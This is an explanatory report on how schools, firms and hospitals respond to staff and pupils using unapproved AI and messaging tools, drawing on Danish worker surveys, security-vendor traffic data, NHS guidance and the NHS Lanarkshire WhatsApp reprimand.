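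Schools can grade work that pupils do under supervision, such as handwritten essays in class, exams or oral questions, instead of trying to prove that pupils cheated at home. The University of Sydney adopted a version of this in 2025, dividing its assessments into "secure" ones, which staff supervise, and "open" ones, in which students may use AI.

The main drawback of oral exams and supervised essays is the time they take. A ten-minute oral exam for each pupil in a class of 30 takes five hours, so a teacher with five such classes would need 25 hours for one round. One supervised essay a week can take a fifth of the lessons in a subject that meets daily. New York City's teachers also have to mark the work without AI, because the city forbids its use in grading.

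Supervised work measures a narrower set of skills. A pupil can't research a topic in depth or redraft an argument after criticism in a 45-minute sitting. Slow writers, anxious pupils and those still learning English may do worse than they would at home. Disabled pupils need the same assistive technology in the exam room as they have in class. A sensible mix bases most of the grade on supervised work and keeps longer projects on the timetable for what they teach.

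Supervised exams protect students' grades better than they protect their learning. In the Norwegian experiment on whether students obey bans, students' plans to use ChatGPT during the course barely depended on whether the final exam was in person. Pupils may copy their homework all term and discover only in the exam that they haven't learned the material, as many in Turkey did. Frequent short tests that count little toward the grade would warn them earlier.

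### The argument over a moratorium

Supporters of a moratorium argue that schools should have evidence of a technology's benefit before introducing it to children. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads the group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, told Chalkbeat that the city should have to show why AI is better for her children than a traditional classroom. Critics also point to chatbots' effects on teenagers' mental health, the use of pupils' data and the cost. Sandra Martinez Roe, a Los Angeles parent, told Education Week that she would rather the district spent the money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants.

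Clancy also thinks that bans give schools bargaining power, because companies will remove their worst features to keep large customers. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, likewise hopes that the pause will lead to safer products for schools. Google's change of terms partly supports this argument, since the company stopped turning on Gemini by default. It also shows that a supplier in a strong enough position can demand something in return.

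Opponents say the ban removes useful tools along with harmful ones. Richard Buery, who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity in New York, objected to a blanket ban through middle school because teachers already use the software to give pupils faster feedback and prepare lessons that parents can use at home. Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education non-profit Digital Promise, told K-12 Dive that banning AI in school software was like trying to remove added sugar from food. He wants schools instead to train adults to guide pupils.

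Brizard's comparison is about whether a ban is feasible, and it proves less than he suggests. New York can stop eight-year-olds from using a chatbot in class without removing every trace of AI. Buery's point about feedback is stronger, but the trials that found gains from AI involved older students, usually with a lot of structure. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that a year without AI at school will set young children back much.

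Bans are harder to justify for teenagers. The Turkish results suggest that unguided use is most likely to harm learning, and a ban on school devices still leaves pupils to use chatbots unguided at home. Los Angeles has also ended the supervised access that its older pupils had. New York's policy makes more sense on this evidence because it keeps some guided use in high schools and teaches every pupil there about AI, although two lessons a year is very little. Some teachers want the ban to cover high schools too, because teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support. That is a serious worry, but most of those conversations probably happen on phones at home, which neither district controls.

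A pause could also be useful if the districts learn from it. Erin Mote, head of the education non-profit InnovateEDU, hopes New York will use the year to build evidence on which tools improve results. The AI Moratorium Coalition, which wants a longer and wider ban, calls the high school pilots "dangerous" and says they treat pupils as "unpaid beta testers".

New York has made it hard to learn from the year. Officials admit that they have little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using, and they declined to release a survey of schools about it, so there is no public baseline. Schools apply to join the pilots, and the city decides each application separately. Those that apply are probably keener on AI than others, which could explain any difference in their results. If more classes apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare those accepted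 with those turned away, at very little extra cost. The advisory coalition is also due to report in April 2027, before the results of that spring's state tests are available. Even those results might come too early to show an effect, since the gains from a phone ban in Florida appeared only in the second year.

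## How did firms move from banning consumer tools to supplying them?

Several of the large firms that banned ChatGPT in 2023 were running their own chatbots within two years. By late 2024, only about 6% of Danish workers in jobs that suit chatbots said their employer banned the tools. Approved tools have since made up a growing share of chatbot use at work, but total use has grown so fast that the number of people using personal accounts has probably risen too.

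### What firms learned from smartphones

In the 2000s a firm usually bought its staff BlackBerrys, and the IT department chose the model, paid the bill and controlled the settings from its own server. Employees who had bought iPhones did not want to carry two phones, but in 2010 most IT departments still did not support the iPhone. Over the next few years many firms adopted "bring your own device", in which the employee chooses and owns the phone and the firm sets the conditions for using it to access company email and files.

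Mobile device management software enforces those terms. An employee who wants work mail enrols the phone by installing an app or a settings file from the employer. The phone then reports to a server that checks for a passcode, encryption and a recent operating system, and refuses access if any is missing. Enrolment can also create a separate work area on the phone, with its own copies of the mail and calendar apps. The firm can stop people from copying text from a work app into a personal one. When someone resigns or loses the phone, the firm erases the work area and leaves personal photos and messages alone.

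In 2010, Apple gave the iPhone the controls that device-management software needs, and Google later built a separate work profile into Android. The separation also matters to employees, because before it, a firm that wanted to remove its mail from a lost phone often had to erase everything on it.

Phones were one part of a wider problem with shadow IT, which also included things like a sales team's private database or a shared folder on a consumer storage service. Research on shadow IT has found that staff benefit by getting a tool that fits the job without waiting for the IT department, and the department can learn what people need. The problems tend to appear later. Nobody fixes security holes in software the IT department doesn't know about, two teams may keep conflicting versions of the same records, and knowledge of how a tool works can leave with the person who set it up. Much of this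 research consists of case studies, which are better for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

How a firm writes its rules also seems to matter. In *Shadow AI is the new shadow IT*, published by the HR software company Deel, Caldwell (2026) cites a study of 433 office workers in the journal *Computers & Security*. Clearer security policies reduced people's intention to get round the rules, while an overload of policies increased it. The study measured intentions, which can differ from behaviour.

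Bring-your-own-device policies do not carry over directly to chatbots. Device management works because company data stay in a part of the phone that the firm can lock or erase. Text that an employee types into a personal ChatGPT account goes to OpenAI's servers, where the employer has no right to see or delete it. A firm that wants similar control over a chatbot has to supply the account.

### From blocks to in-house chatbots

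Samsung told its staff to stop using generative AI in 2023, as Canale and Soulis recount, because some of them had put sensitive source code into a public chatbot. The ban covered company devices and networks, and Samsung described it as temporary while it prepared a secure alternative. That November it presented its own AI model, Gauss, initially for internal use.

Apple, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America banned staff from using ChatGPT in 2023, mainly because of data privacy concerns, according to *Bosses struggle to police workers' use of AI*, a 2024 Financial Times article published in The Irish Times. Banks were also cautious because regulators require them to keep records of business messages, which they cannot do when employees use personal accounts.

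Walmart went from blocking ChatGPT to supplying its own chatbot within a year. It blocked ChatGPT soon after the launch, which gave it time to build an alternative. By the end of February 2023 it had let staff back in with a warning not to enter company information, and in August 2023 it gave about 50,000 American office staff its own chatbot, My Assistant. Jerry Geisler, the company's chief information security officer, told the Financial Times, "We started at 'block', but we didn't want to maintain 'block'."

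Walmart still allowed outside chatbots alongside My Assistant, provided staff kept private and company information out of them, and it monitored what staff sent to the chatbots from company devices. When someone broke the rule, a member of the security team contacted them at once, asked what they were trying to do and pointed them to a safer tool. Geisler said that "close to zero" of these people did it again. That is the company's own account, and it covers only company devices.

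JPMorgan Chase took longer. It restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, began giving staff its own LLM Suite in the summer of 2024 and had extended it to about 200,000 people by mid-2025. Like Walmart's 50,000, the 200,000 is the number of people with access, which can be much larger than the number who use the tool.

Unlike Samsung, few of these firms trained a model from scratch. Most in-house chatbots in Denmark, for example, are versions of ChatGPT with a company login and a few added features. The business contract and company login restore most of the control that a firm loses when staff use personal accounts, even if the model is the same.

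Smaller firms have had to do this with fewer resources. GingerMay, a British communications agency, started with a blanket ban, then let staff use its ChatGPT subscription for internal work if an executive approved each use. Its founder, Victoria Usher, told the Financial Times that the worst outcome would be staff using their own accounts, because the company would lose control of what they entered. She also doubted that the company could keep approving every use. Asking an executive takes longer than opening a free chatbot, so a rule like this may lead staff to use their own accounts instead.

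In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, had grown rapidly up to March 2026 because more firms were buying it and existing customers were using it more. The most junior staff used it especially intensively. All five researchers have OpenAI affiliations. Their records cover the accounts that employers bought, so the study cannot show what happened to the same people's personal accounts.

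### What happened to use in Denmark

The fullest evidence on employers' policies and chatbot use comes from surveys by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. They chose 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers, accountants, lawyers and office clerks, in which a chatbot could save a lot of time on at least one task. The agency sent the invitations to people's official digital mailboxes, and the researchers could link the answers to government records of jobs and pay.

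For the first survey in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) contacted 100,000 workers between November 2023 and January 2024, and 29% responded. About 40% had used ChatGPT for work. The main reasons people gave for not using it were restrictions on its use and a need for training. Few said they feared losing their jobs or becoming dependent on it.

In an experiment within the survey, the researchers showed randomly chosen workers expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own tasks. This moved the workers' beliefs about 15% closer to the experts' view, but they were no more likely to use ChatGPT in the following two weeks. The result fits the workers' own explanation that rules and lack of training held them back.

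The second survey, in November and December 2024, covered what employers were doing. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. The researchers chose workplaces at random within each occupation and invited all the relevant staff there, which let them compare colleagues' answers. They also randomly varied the prize for taking part, and found that people who needed a bigger incentive gave similar answers to the rest.

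About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them, 6% said it prohibited them, and the remaining 30% or so reported no clear policy. Bans were most persistent in occupations such as financial advice, where workers handle sensitive data, and law, where mistakes matter a great deal. 38% of firms had their own chatbot, and 30% of employees had taken a course on using one.

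Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported that 83% of workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use had used a chatbot for work, compared with 47% of those whose employers did not. Daily use was 21% with encouragement and 8% without. Without encouragement, women were 11.9 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot than men in the same occupation. The gap was 5 points with encouragement and 3.6 points where employers provided training.

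The narrower gender gap is good news, but part of the narrowing would have happened whatever had raised adoption, because any group has less room to lag behind when 83% of people have used a tool. The measure also counts people who tried a chatbot only once. The researchers found that encouragement alone may even widen the gap in frequent use, while training narrowed the gap at every level of use.

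The same survey of Danish workers provides some of the best evidence on workplace bans. Where employers prohibited chatbots, adoption was roughly a third of the baseline rate, or about 16% of workers if the baseline is the 47% adoption rate without encouragement. A much larger share of Norwegian students said they would ignore a professor's ban, but employees have more to lose, and the Danish workers were reporting what they had done, not what they would do. About 80% of the gender gap remained under a ban, so men were still several percentage points more likely than women to use a chatbot, and perhaps almost twice as likely.

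### Why the Danish figures do not prove that encouragement works

The gap between 47% and 83% compares different workers at one point in time. The researchers estimated it with an equation of this form:

Y = γ′X + βE + ε

Y is the outcome, for example 1 if a worker has used a chatbot at work and 0 if not. X stands for the worker's occupation, age, gender and experience, E is whether the employer encourages chatbots, and ε is everything else that affects use. The estimate of β is the difference in use between workers whose employers encouraged chatbots and similar workers in the same occupation whose employers did not. It equals the effect of encouragement only if nothing in ε is correlated with encouragement.

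That condition could easily fail. Suppose 80 of the 100 lawyers at one firm already use chatbots, and the partners respond by announcing that they encourage it. At a second firm, 45 of 100 lawyers use them, and the partners say nothing. The survey would show a 35-point difference even if the announcement had changed nobody's behaviour. Firms may also attract different kinds of people, and keen users are more likely to have noticed their employer's policy.

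Humlum and Vestergaard tested several of these explanations, and their results held after they adjusted for firms' age, size and productivity and for the detailed mix of tasks within each occupation. The results also held when they used colleagues' reports of the employer's policy instead of the worker's own, because keen users are more likely to notice a policy. Measurable characteristics of firms explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, so similar firms had often chosen different policies.

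This evidence does not rule out the pattern seen at the two law firms, because the survey cannot measure how enthusiastic staff were before the policy. A difference-in-differences study of adoption would help, but it would need data on the same workplaces before and after they began to encourage chatbots. The researchers used that method for pay and working hours, for which government records go back years, and found no effect larger than 2%.

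Humlum and Vestergaard's later paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), is more cautious. It calls its estimates for employers' policies descriptive, whereas the 2025 version said these policies "boost adoption". It also looks at different employer actions separately instead of comparing all the firms that encouraged use with all the others.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
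|---|---|
| None of the three below | 41% |
| Supplied a chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The 41% is lower than the earlier 47% because the earlier group included firms that supplied a chatbot or training without encouraging use. Likewise, the 83% was an average that included firms doing all three. The new figures break down the same survey more finely, so they do not contradict the old ones. The fall in the gender gap from 11.9 points to 5 comes from the 2025 version of the paper, because the main discussion of adoption in the 2026 version no longer covers the gap.

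Firms that only buy a chatbot may see less use than firms that only encourage it. Workers whose employer supplied a chatbot and did nothing else were 16 percentage points more likely to have used one than workers whose employer did nothing, while those whose employer only encouraged use were 35 points more likely. The researchers suggest that firms which supply a tool or training without encouragement may be trying to prevent misuse more than to raise productivity, and staff may draw the same conclusion.

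An employer that encourages chatbot use without supplying a chatbot is in effect telling people to use consumer tools. Employees no longer have to hide their use, but work data still go to personal accounts. Encouragement can therefore raise both adoption and the risk of leaks.

A randomised trial gives some evidence that the workplace itself affects whether people use AI tools. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at large firms for six months. Half of them received Microsoft's Copilot, an AI tool built into the programs they already used for email and documents. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that the firm people worked for was a key influence on whether they used it. The trial doesn't establish what the high-use firms did differently, because the researchers randomised access to the tool and not the employer's attitude.

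### Do approved tools replace personal accounts?

A firm that supplies a chatbot to protect its data needs to know how many staff then stop using their own accounts. The Danish surveys don't show this, because they measure whether people use chatbots for work but not which account they use. Evidence on switching comes mainly from companies that sell advice or security software, and their figures look contradictory at first.

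The most pessimistic evidence comes from the research and advisory company Gartner (2026), which surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Of the employees with access to an employer's AI tool, 88% also used personal AI tools for work. In a survey of 574 Australians, Gartner (2026) found that 38% were expected to use AI in their jobs. Of those, 85% had tools from their employer and 86% also used personal ones.

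The 88% figure cannot show that approved tools fail because there is no earlier figure to compare it with, though many articles cite it as proof. Someone who used a personal account for everything last year and now opens it once a month still counts among the 88%. Gartner's announcement also omits the question's wording and how often people used each tool, and some employers permit personal tools.

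Netskope sells software that monitors and controls the use of cloud services, and its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026 uses traffic from its customers. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share on accounts their organisation managed rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%.

The number of people using AI tripled in the average organisation, so this is weaker evidence of displacement than it appears. The table applies Netskope's percentages to an organisation that started with 100 AI users.

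| | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 100 | 300 |
| Personal account only | 74 | 114 |
| Both | 4 | 27 |
| Managed account only | 21 | 159 |

The number of people using a personal account, alone or alongside a managed one, rises from 78 to 141, an increase of about 80%. The calculation is rough because the averages may not come from the same mix of organisations. Still, the share on personal accounts would have had to fall to 26% to keep the number constant, and it is well above that.

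Whether the approved tools helped depends on what would have happened without them. If use had tripled anyway and the split between personal and managed accounts had stayed the same, 234 people would have been on personal accounts instead of 141. On that assumption, managed accounts kept 93 people off personal ones. The benefit is smaller if some people started using AI because their employer supplied it and then opened a personal account too. Employers were also tightening other controls, so blocking may account for part of the shift. By the end of the period, 28% of Netskope's customers had real-time controls on personal ChatGPT accounts.

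Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers almost the same period and found a much smaller shift. It found that 67% of AI users were on non-corporate accounts, only slightly below the 72% that the security company DomainTools reported for the previous year. Regular use tripled over the same year, so the number of employees regularly using AI on such accounts probably rose from about 11 to 30 in every 100.

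The gap between 47% and 67% may be partly due to timing. Netskope's figure is the level at the end of a year of rapid decline, whereas Verizon's may average over the whole year. The organisations and the software also differ. The two sources agree on the main point, that the share on personal accounts fell while the number rose.

In Netskope's data, about 15% of people with a managed account also used a personal one (9 out of every 62), compared with 88% in Gartner's survey. Netskope's share was about 16% a year earlier. Gartner's survey covers employees' own phones on mobile networks, which Netskope's software does not. People may also have told Gartner about a tool they used only once. The true rate for regular use probably lies between the two figures, but they are too far apart for either to be a safe basis for planning.

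### What counts as a personal account

The number of accounts is an imperfect measure of company data leaks, because people use both personal and company accounts for both work and private tasks. Harmonic Security, another company that sells protection against such leaks, analysed about 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds*, 64.5% of the time people spent on personal accounts was for work. The rest may be harmless. People also did 45.6% of their personal AI use on plans their employer had paid for. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a language model classified the use as work or personal, so the exact percentages depend on how it did so.

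Employees also use work email addresses to open personal AI subscriptions outside their employer's contract. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser security firm that Akamai bought. About 47% of AI conversations at work ran through personal identities and 53% through corporate ones. Of the corporate ones, 14.4% were on these personal subscriptions, so only about 45% of all the conversations ran under a business licence. A firm that checks only whether staff sign in with their work email would miss these subscriptions.

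More than 60% of ChatGPT conversations ran through personal identities, compared with about 9% for the version of Copilot that comes with Microsoft's office software. The gap is partly by design, since people generally get the office version through an employer. But it also suggests that a tool built into programs people already have open can attract use without a separate sign-up.

The counts of actual leaks are a little more encouraging. In Netskope's data, cases of people sending sensitive information to AI tools against company policy doubled in a year while users tripled and prompts rose sixfold. The rate per user fell by about a third, though the average organisation still recorded 223 cases a month. Netskope warns that many leaks go uncounted because half of organisations have no enforceable data policy for AI.

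### Why people keep their own account

Caldwell's interviews give some reasons why an approved tool may fail to replace a personal one. Loc Dang, who works in digital marketing, said his company's options were more limited than what he already used, and that "the biggest gap was not intelligence, it was friction". Aditya Gaur, who works on clients' websites, returned to personal subscriptions after the company's tool broke a major client's site. Marketing staff at a healthcare organisation lost their usual AI tools and received a replacement that crashed regularly and needed three extra approvals for each piece of writing. Within a week, everyone on the team had found a workaround.

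Ariana Rodriguez had no complaint about the Copilot her employer supplied, but she kept her personal account because she had built up years of conversations in it and no longer had to explain what she wanted. Smartphones created less of this entrenchment, because an employee could add work mail to a phone without giving up anything on it. An employer that supplies a chatbot three years late is asking people to start again, and the longer it waits between banning a tool and replacing it, the more they lose by switching.

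Other employers in the interviews had more success. Parallel Learning, which has more than 300 employees, found over 40 outside AI services connected to company accounts. It blocked a few that posed specific risks, paid for several leading chatbots, and built an internal tool for data that staff could not safely put into consumer tools. Meryll Dindin, its head of technology, said monitoring showed that people moved to the supported tools as those improved. The account is plausible, but no published numbers support it, and it comes from the person who ran the programme, on the website of a company that sells HR software.

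Gartner offers another reason why staff use both personal and company tools. Those who did were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only company tools. This may mean that the personal tools are better, or that the keenest users use more tools and would report large savings anyway. A firm could find out by asking staff which tasks they use personal tools for, provided they can answer without getting into trouble.

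### Measuring a rollout properly

The clearest before-and-after figure for a single organisation comes from Aona, which sells software for controlling AI use. Staff at one customer sent 92.8% fewer prompts to unapproved AI tools in the 30 days after the customer switched on the controls. The customer had blocked unwanted services and checked what people typed into the approved ones, so the figure measures the effect of enforcement, not of supplying a tool.

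Large firms rarely give everyone a new tool on the same day, so a firm could run a better test of whether an approved chatbot reduces personal use with little extra effort. It could randomly choose which teams get the chatbot first, much as the Copilot trial did with individual workers. It could then count visits to consumer chatbots on company devices in both groups and survey both groups anonymously about chatbot use on their phones. Data from the teams still waiting would show how fast personal use was growing without the approved tool, a figure missing from all the traffic data.

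## What do hospitals do when clinicians bring their own tools?

Health services have usually tolerated or discouraged the tools that clinicians bring to work, and later supplied approved ones that have only partly replaced them. Firms did much the same, but hospitals have more at stake because they hold patients' records and a slow reply can injure someone, so forbidding a tool can also be risky.

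### From pagers to WhatsApp

A hospital pager beeps to tell a doctor to phone someone back. *How can WhatsApp® facilitate the future of medical education and clinical practice?* reports that the doctor often doesn't know who is calling or from where, and may wait a long time for an answer. Doctors can spend up to 20% of their working time answering pages, according to *Effects of Introducing a Secure Web-based Messenger Application for Communication* (Corbett, Chapman and colleagues, 2019).

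Clinicians can use WhatsApp to send a question, with a photograph if necessary, to the whole team at once. In one orthopaedic unit, nine doctors below consultant rank exchanged 5,492 messages in six months, about 30 a day, and most replies came within seconds, according to *The Use of WhatsApp Smartphone Messaging Improves Communication Efficiency*.

By 2018, 43% of staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) relied on consumer messaging apps at work, according to figures from the mobile technology supplier CommonTime reported in Computer Weekly's *Nearly half of NHS staff rely on instant messaging at work*. Among NHS trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals, 58% had no policy discouraging the apps and 56% offered no alternative. Seventeen trusts banned the apps, and six listed WhatsApp or iMessage as an official channel.

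CommonTime also estimated that some 29,000 staff had faced disciplinary action for using these apps, according to *NHS staff use apps inappropriately at work*. The company extrapolated from a survey of just over 800 people, so the estimate is probably based on about 20 respondents.

In November 2018 NHS England and three other national bodies issued guidance that allowed WhatsApp under certain conditions. Staff could use it only where their own organisation offered no "suitable alternative", Computer Weekly reported. They had to copy any clinical advice into the patient's record and delete the original messages, according to NHS England's *Instant messaging services a vital part of the NHS toolkit* (2018). NHS England's current guidance, *Using mobile messaging*, still allows consumer apps if staff have no practical alternative and the benefits outweigh the risk. Staff should also turn off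 message previews on the lock screen and keep work groups separate from social ones.

This is a permissive default with conditions. Its weakness is that a busy nurse may have to judge what counts as a practical alternative. In *Instant Messaging in Clinical Settings*, the privacy campaign medConfidential complains that NHS England never told clinicians which app to use instead.

### NHS Lanarkshire

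On 11 March 2020, NHS Lanarkshire, a Scottish health board, decided to let its pandemic command group use WhatsApp. It made the app available for staff to download to their work phones. Managers expected people to send only basic information, but the board had no policy on WhatsApp and did not assess the risks to patients' data. Thirteen days later, a clinical team that had cut back its time in the office started a WhatsApp group to replace its office conversations.

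Over the next two years, 26 staff had access to the group, and its members posted patients' names at least 533 times, often with phone numbers or dates of birth. They also shared 15 images and three videos. Someone added an outsider to the group by mistake. Staff told the board's investigators that they had thought WhatsApp was secure because it encrypts messages, and that some of them had asked their managers about it and received unclear guidance.

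These details come from the *Reprimand* that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued in July 2023. A reprimand is a formal rebuke without a fine. In the ICO's announcement (ICO, 2023), the commissioner, John Edwards, accepted that the board had been under huge pressure but saw "no excuse for letting data protection standards slip".

The board told the ICO that it had never approved WhatsApp for patients' data. But it had put the app on staff work phones, which a nurse could reasonably take as permission. An institution that supplies a tool for one purpose has to tell people what else they may use it for.

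The board's response also destroyed evidence, because seizing and wiping the phones deleted the group chat. The board had already lost other work messages when it recycled phone numbers. It told only the patients whose details the outsider could see, arguing that the news would cause the others needless stress.

### Did approved apps replace WhatsApp?

Trusts that wanted staff off WhatsApp chose different replacements. East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust (2019) removed WhatsApp from its devices and signed a contract with Siilo, a messaging app for clinicians. University Hospitals Bristol's *Instant Messaging Policy* names Careflow Connect, which links messages to the trust's patient records system. Mersey Care's *Instant messaging* page allows patient details only in Microsoft Teams. By contrast, Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Instant messaging guidance* describes "clear advantages" in using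 WhatsApp within a care team, as long as staff record clinical decisions properly.

Few hospitals have measured the effects of their responses to clinicians bringing their own tools. Corbett and colleagues surveyed newly qualified doctors at an Irish hospital in May 2018, then surveyed a new group in August, after the hospital had introduced an approved app, Medxnote, and required them to download it.

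| What doctors reported | Before (30 doctors) | After (31 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Team mainly used WhatsApp to communicate | 100% | 81% |
| Sent or received identifiable patient information by messaging app | 97% | 81% |
| Sent or received identifiable clinical images by messaging app | 93% | 55% |
| Stored clinical images on their phone | 93% | 39% |

Most teams stayed on WhatsApp. What people sent over the apps changed much more, but the app may not have caused this. The second group had also heard a talk on data protection, and the EU's strict new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), came into force in late May. Doctors may also be less willing to admit to a habit they have just learned may be illegal.

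A messaging app is useful only if colleagues answer on it, which makes WhatsApp hard to replace one hospital at a time. *Adoption and Use of Social Media in Health Care Among Medical Residents* (2026) found that habit was the only significant factor in trainee doctors' use of WhatsApp. A doctor who changes hospitals may also have to learn a new approved app, while WhatsApp is the same everywhere.

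Rules seem to do even less when hospitals don't offer a replacement tool. *When practice outpaces policy* (Ben Michael Vinker and Peled-Raz, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of Israeli hospital staff in which all 132 physicians and 97% of 151 nurses used WhatsApp for work. Staff often shared identifiable information despite policies against it, which the researchers call a "normalization of non-compliance". The researchers recruited many participants through WhatsApp groups, so near-universal use is unsurprising, but staff probably wouldn't have been in those groups if the rules had worked.

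### How many clinicians use unapproved chatbots?

In the most quoted survey, Wolters Kluwer (2026) questioned 518 American clinicians and administrators in December 2025. Forty per cent had come across an unapproved AI tool at work, and 17% had used one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. About half of those who gave reasons wanted to work faster, as in other industries.

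One in ten said they had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care. Fierce Healthcare reports this as a share of all respondents, which would make it more than half of those who had used an unapproved tool. That seems high, since half the sample were administrators. Wolters Kluwer also sells its own AI product for clinical decisions, as Healthcare Dive points out, so it benefits when hospitals worry about the alternatives.

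Black Book Market Research reported much higher use. In its survey of 136 front-line staff, 58% had used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini for work in the past month, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*. That figure may include approved use, because some hospitals license Copilot. In the same survey, 17% of those using unapproved AI sometimes or often included identifiable patient data, and another 27% said they rarely did but that "it might slip".

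British surveys have larger samples and are not run by companies selling AI tools. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025), written with the Royal College of General Practitioners, surveyed 2,108 family doctors (GPs). It found that 13% used AI tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. GPs in focus groups said that some regional NHS bodies forbade all AI while others encouraged it.

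*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British GPs. A quarter had used generative AI in clinical work, up from 20% a year earlier, and 71% of those users had used ChatGPT. Only 3% said their employer had prohibited generative AI, and 95% had received no training from their employer.

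The 35 GPs who reported a ban were more likely than other GPs to have used generative AI. As with the similar pattern in the Melbourne survey, this doesn't show that bans encourage use. GPs were asked whether they had ever used the tools, so someone who stopped when the ban began still counts as a user.

Figures from 2026 are higher, but they include approved tools. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. It also found that 71% were concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided.

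| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer, December 2025 | 518 US clinicians and administrators | 17% had used an unapproved AI tool |
| Black Book | 136 US front-line staff | 58% had used a general AI tool for work in the past month |
| Nuffield Trust, 2025 | 2,108 UK GPs | 15% used AI tools they had obtained themselves |
| Blease and colleagues, January 2025 | 1,005 UK GPs | 25% had used generative AI in clinical work |
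| AMA, early 2026 | US physicians | 72% used AI in their practice, approved or not |

The two results that come closest to measuring unapproved use are similar, at 17% and 15%, but the samples include different professions in different countries, and use has probably risen since.

Hospital departments also bring in tools without central approval. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Imprivata in which nearly three-quarters of health organisations at least sometimes deployed AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 health leaders had discovered a tool built with AI handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge.

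### How a referral letter can go wrong

Suppose a GP pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account and asks for a referral letter. A company with no contract with the practice now has the notes. If the patient asks for a copy of all the data the practice holds about them, the practice won't know the chat exists.

The law makes the practice responsible for patients' data. Under the UK's version of GDPR, a health organisation must keep that data secure, consider the risks before it introduces a tool, and have a written contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, similarly requires a contract called a business associate agreement. A free chatbot account normally comes with neither contract. These rules don't stop a doctor from asking a chatbot about a drug's side effects, because the question doesn't identify a patient.

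A chatbot writing a clinical note may leave out an allergy or change a dose. If a GP misses the mistake and pastes the note into the patient's record, the next doctor sees no sign that AI wrote it. The GP can also paste a correct note into the wrong patient's record. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer, told Healthcare Dive that the people meant to check these tools may not catch the errors.

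If the patient is harmed, it may be unclear who pays. The GP cannot point to the practice's approval, and the practice has no contract that makes the supplier share the cost. In the Nuffield Trust survey, four in five GPs who used AI worried about professional liability. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven kinds of regulation that would increase their trust in AI, they put clear liability rules first.

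Unapproved use can also break medical device rules. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) explain that EU law requires software intended for diagnosis or treatment to pass an assessment before clinical use, and that ChatGPT had not passed one. They analysed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians who used AI in the winter of 2023–24. Some asked ChatGPT for a second opinion on rare cases, as they might ask a colleague, usually through a personal account on their own device.

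### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Companies design scribes for clinics and hope to sell them to hospitals, but a doctor can start using one alone, on a personal phone. In Blease and colleagues' survey, 18% of the GPs who used generative AI used a scribe made by Heidi Health, slightly more than used Microsoft Copilot.

In April 2025 NHS England published its first *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025). Six weeks later, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice", as quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. NHS England told organisations not to use them. According to SSLMCs, which represents local GP committees, any product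 that summarised consultations needed at least Class 1 medical device status, the lowest-risk category. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that the trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for a non-compliant tool.

NHS England then made it easier to find a compliant product. In January 2026 it opened a registry of scribe suppliers, according to *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. Suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete, so a listing is weaker than an approval. Hospitals must still assess the product's safety. They must also connect it to their patient records, which removes the need to copy and paste. The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* limits pilots to four months.

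The device requirement lasted about a year for some scribes. In July 2026 the UK's medicines and devices regulator confirmed that some products that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician to review are not medical devices, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). Products meant to support diagnosis or treatment still count as devices. Some doctors may therefore have used tools in 2025 that broke a requirement regulators later decided did not apply. The risks to patients' data, and the duty to assess them, did not change.

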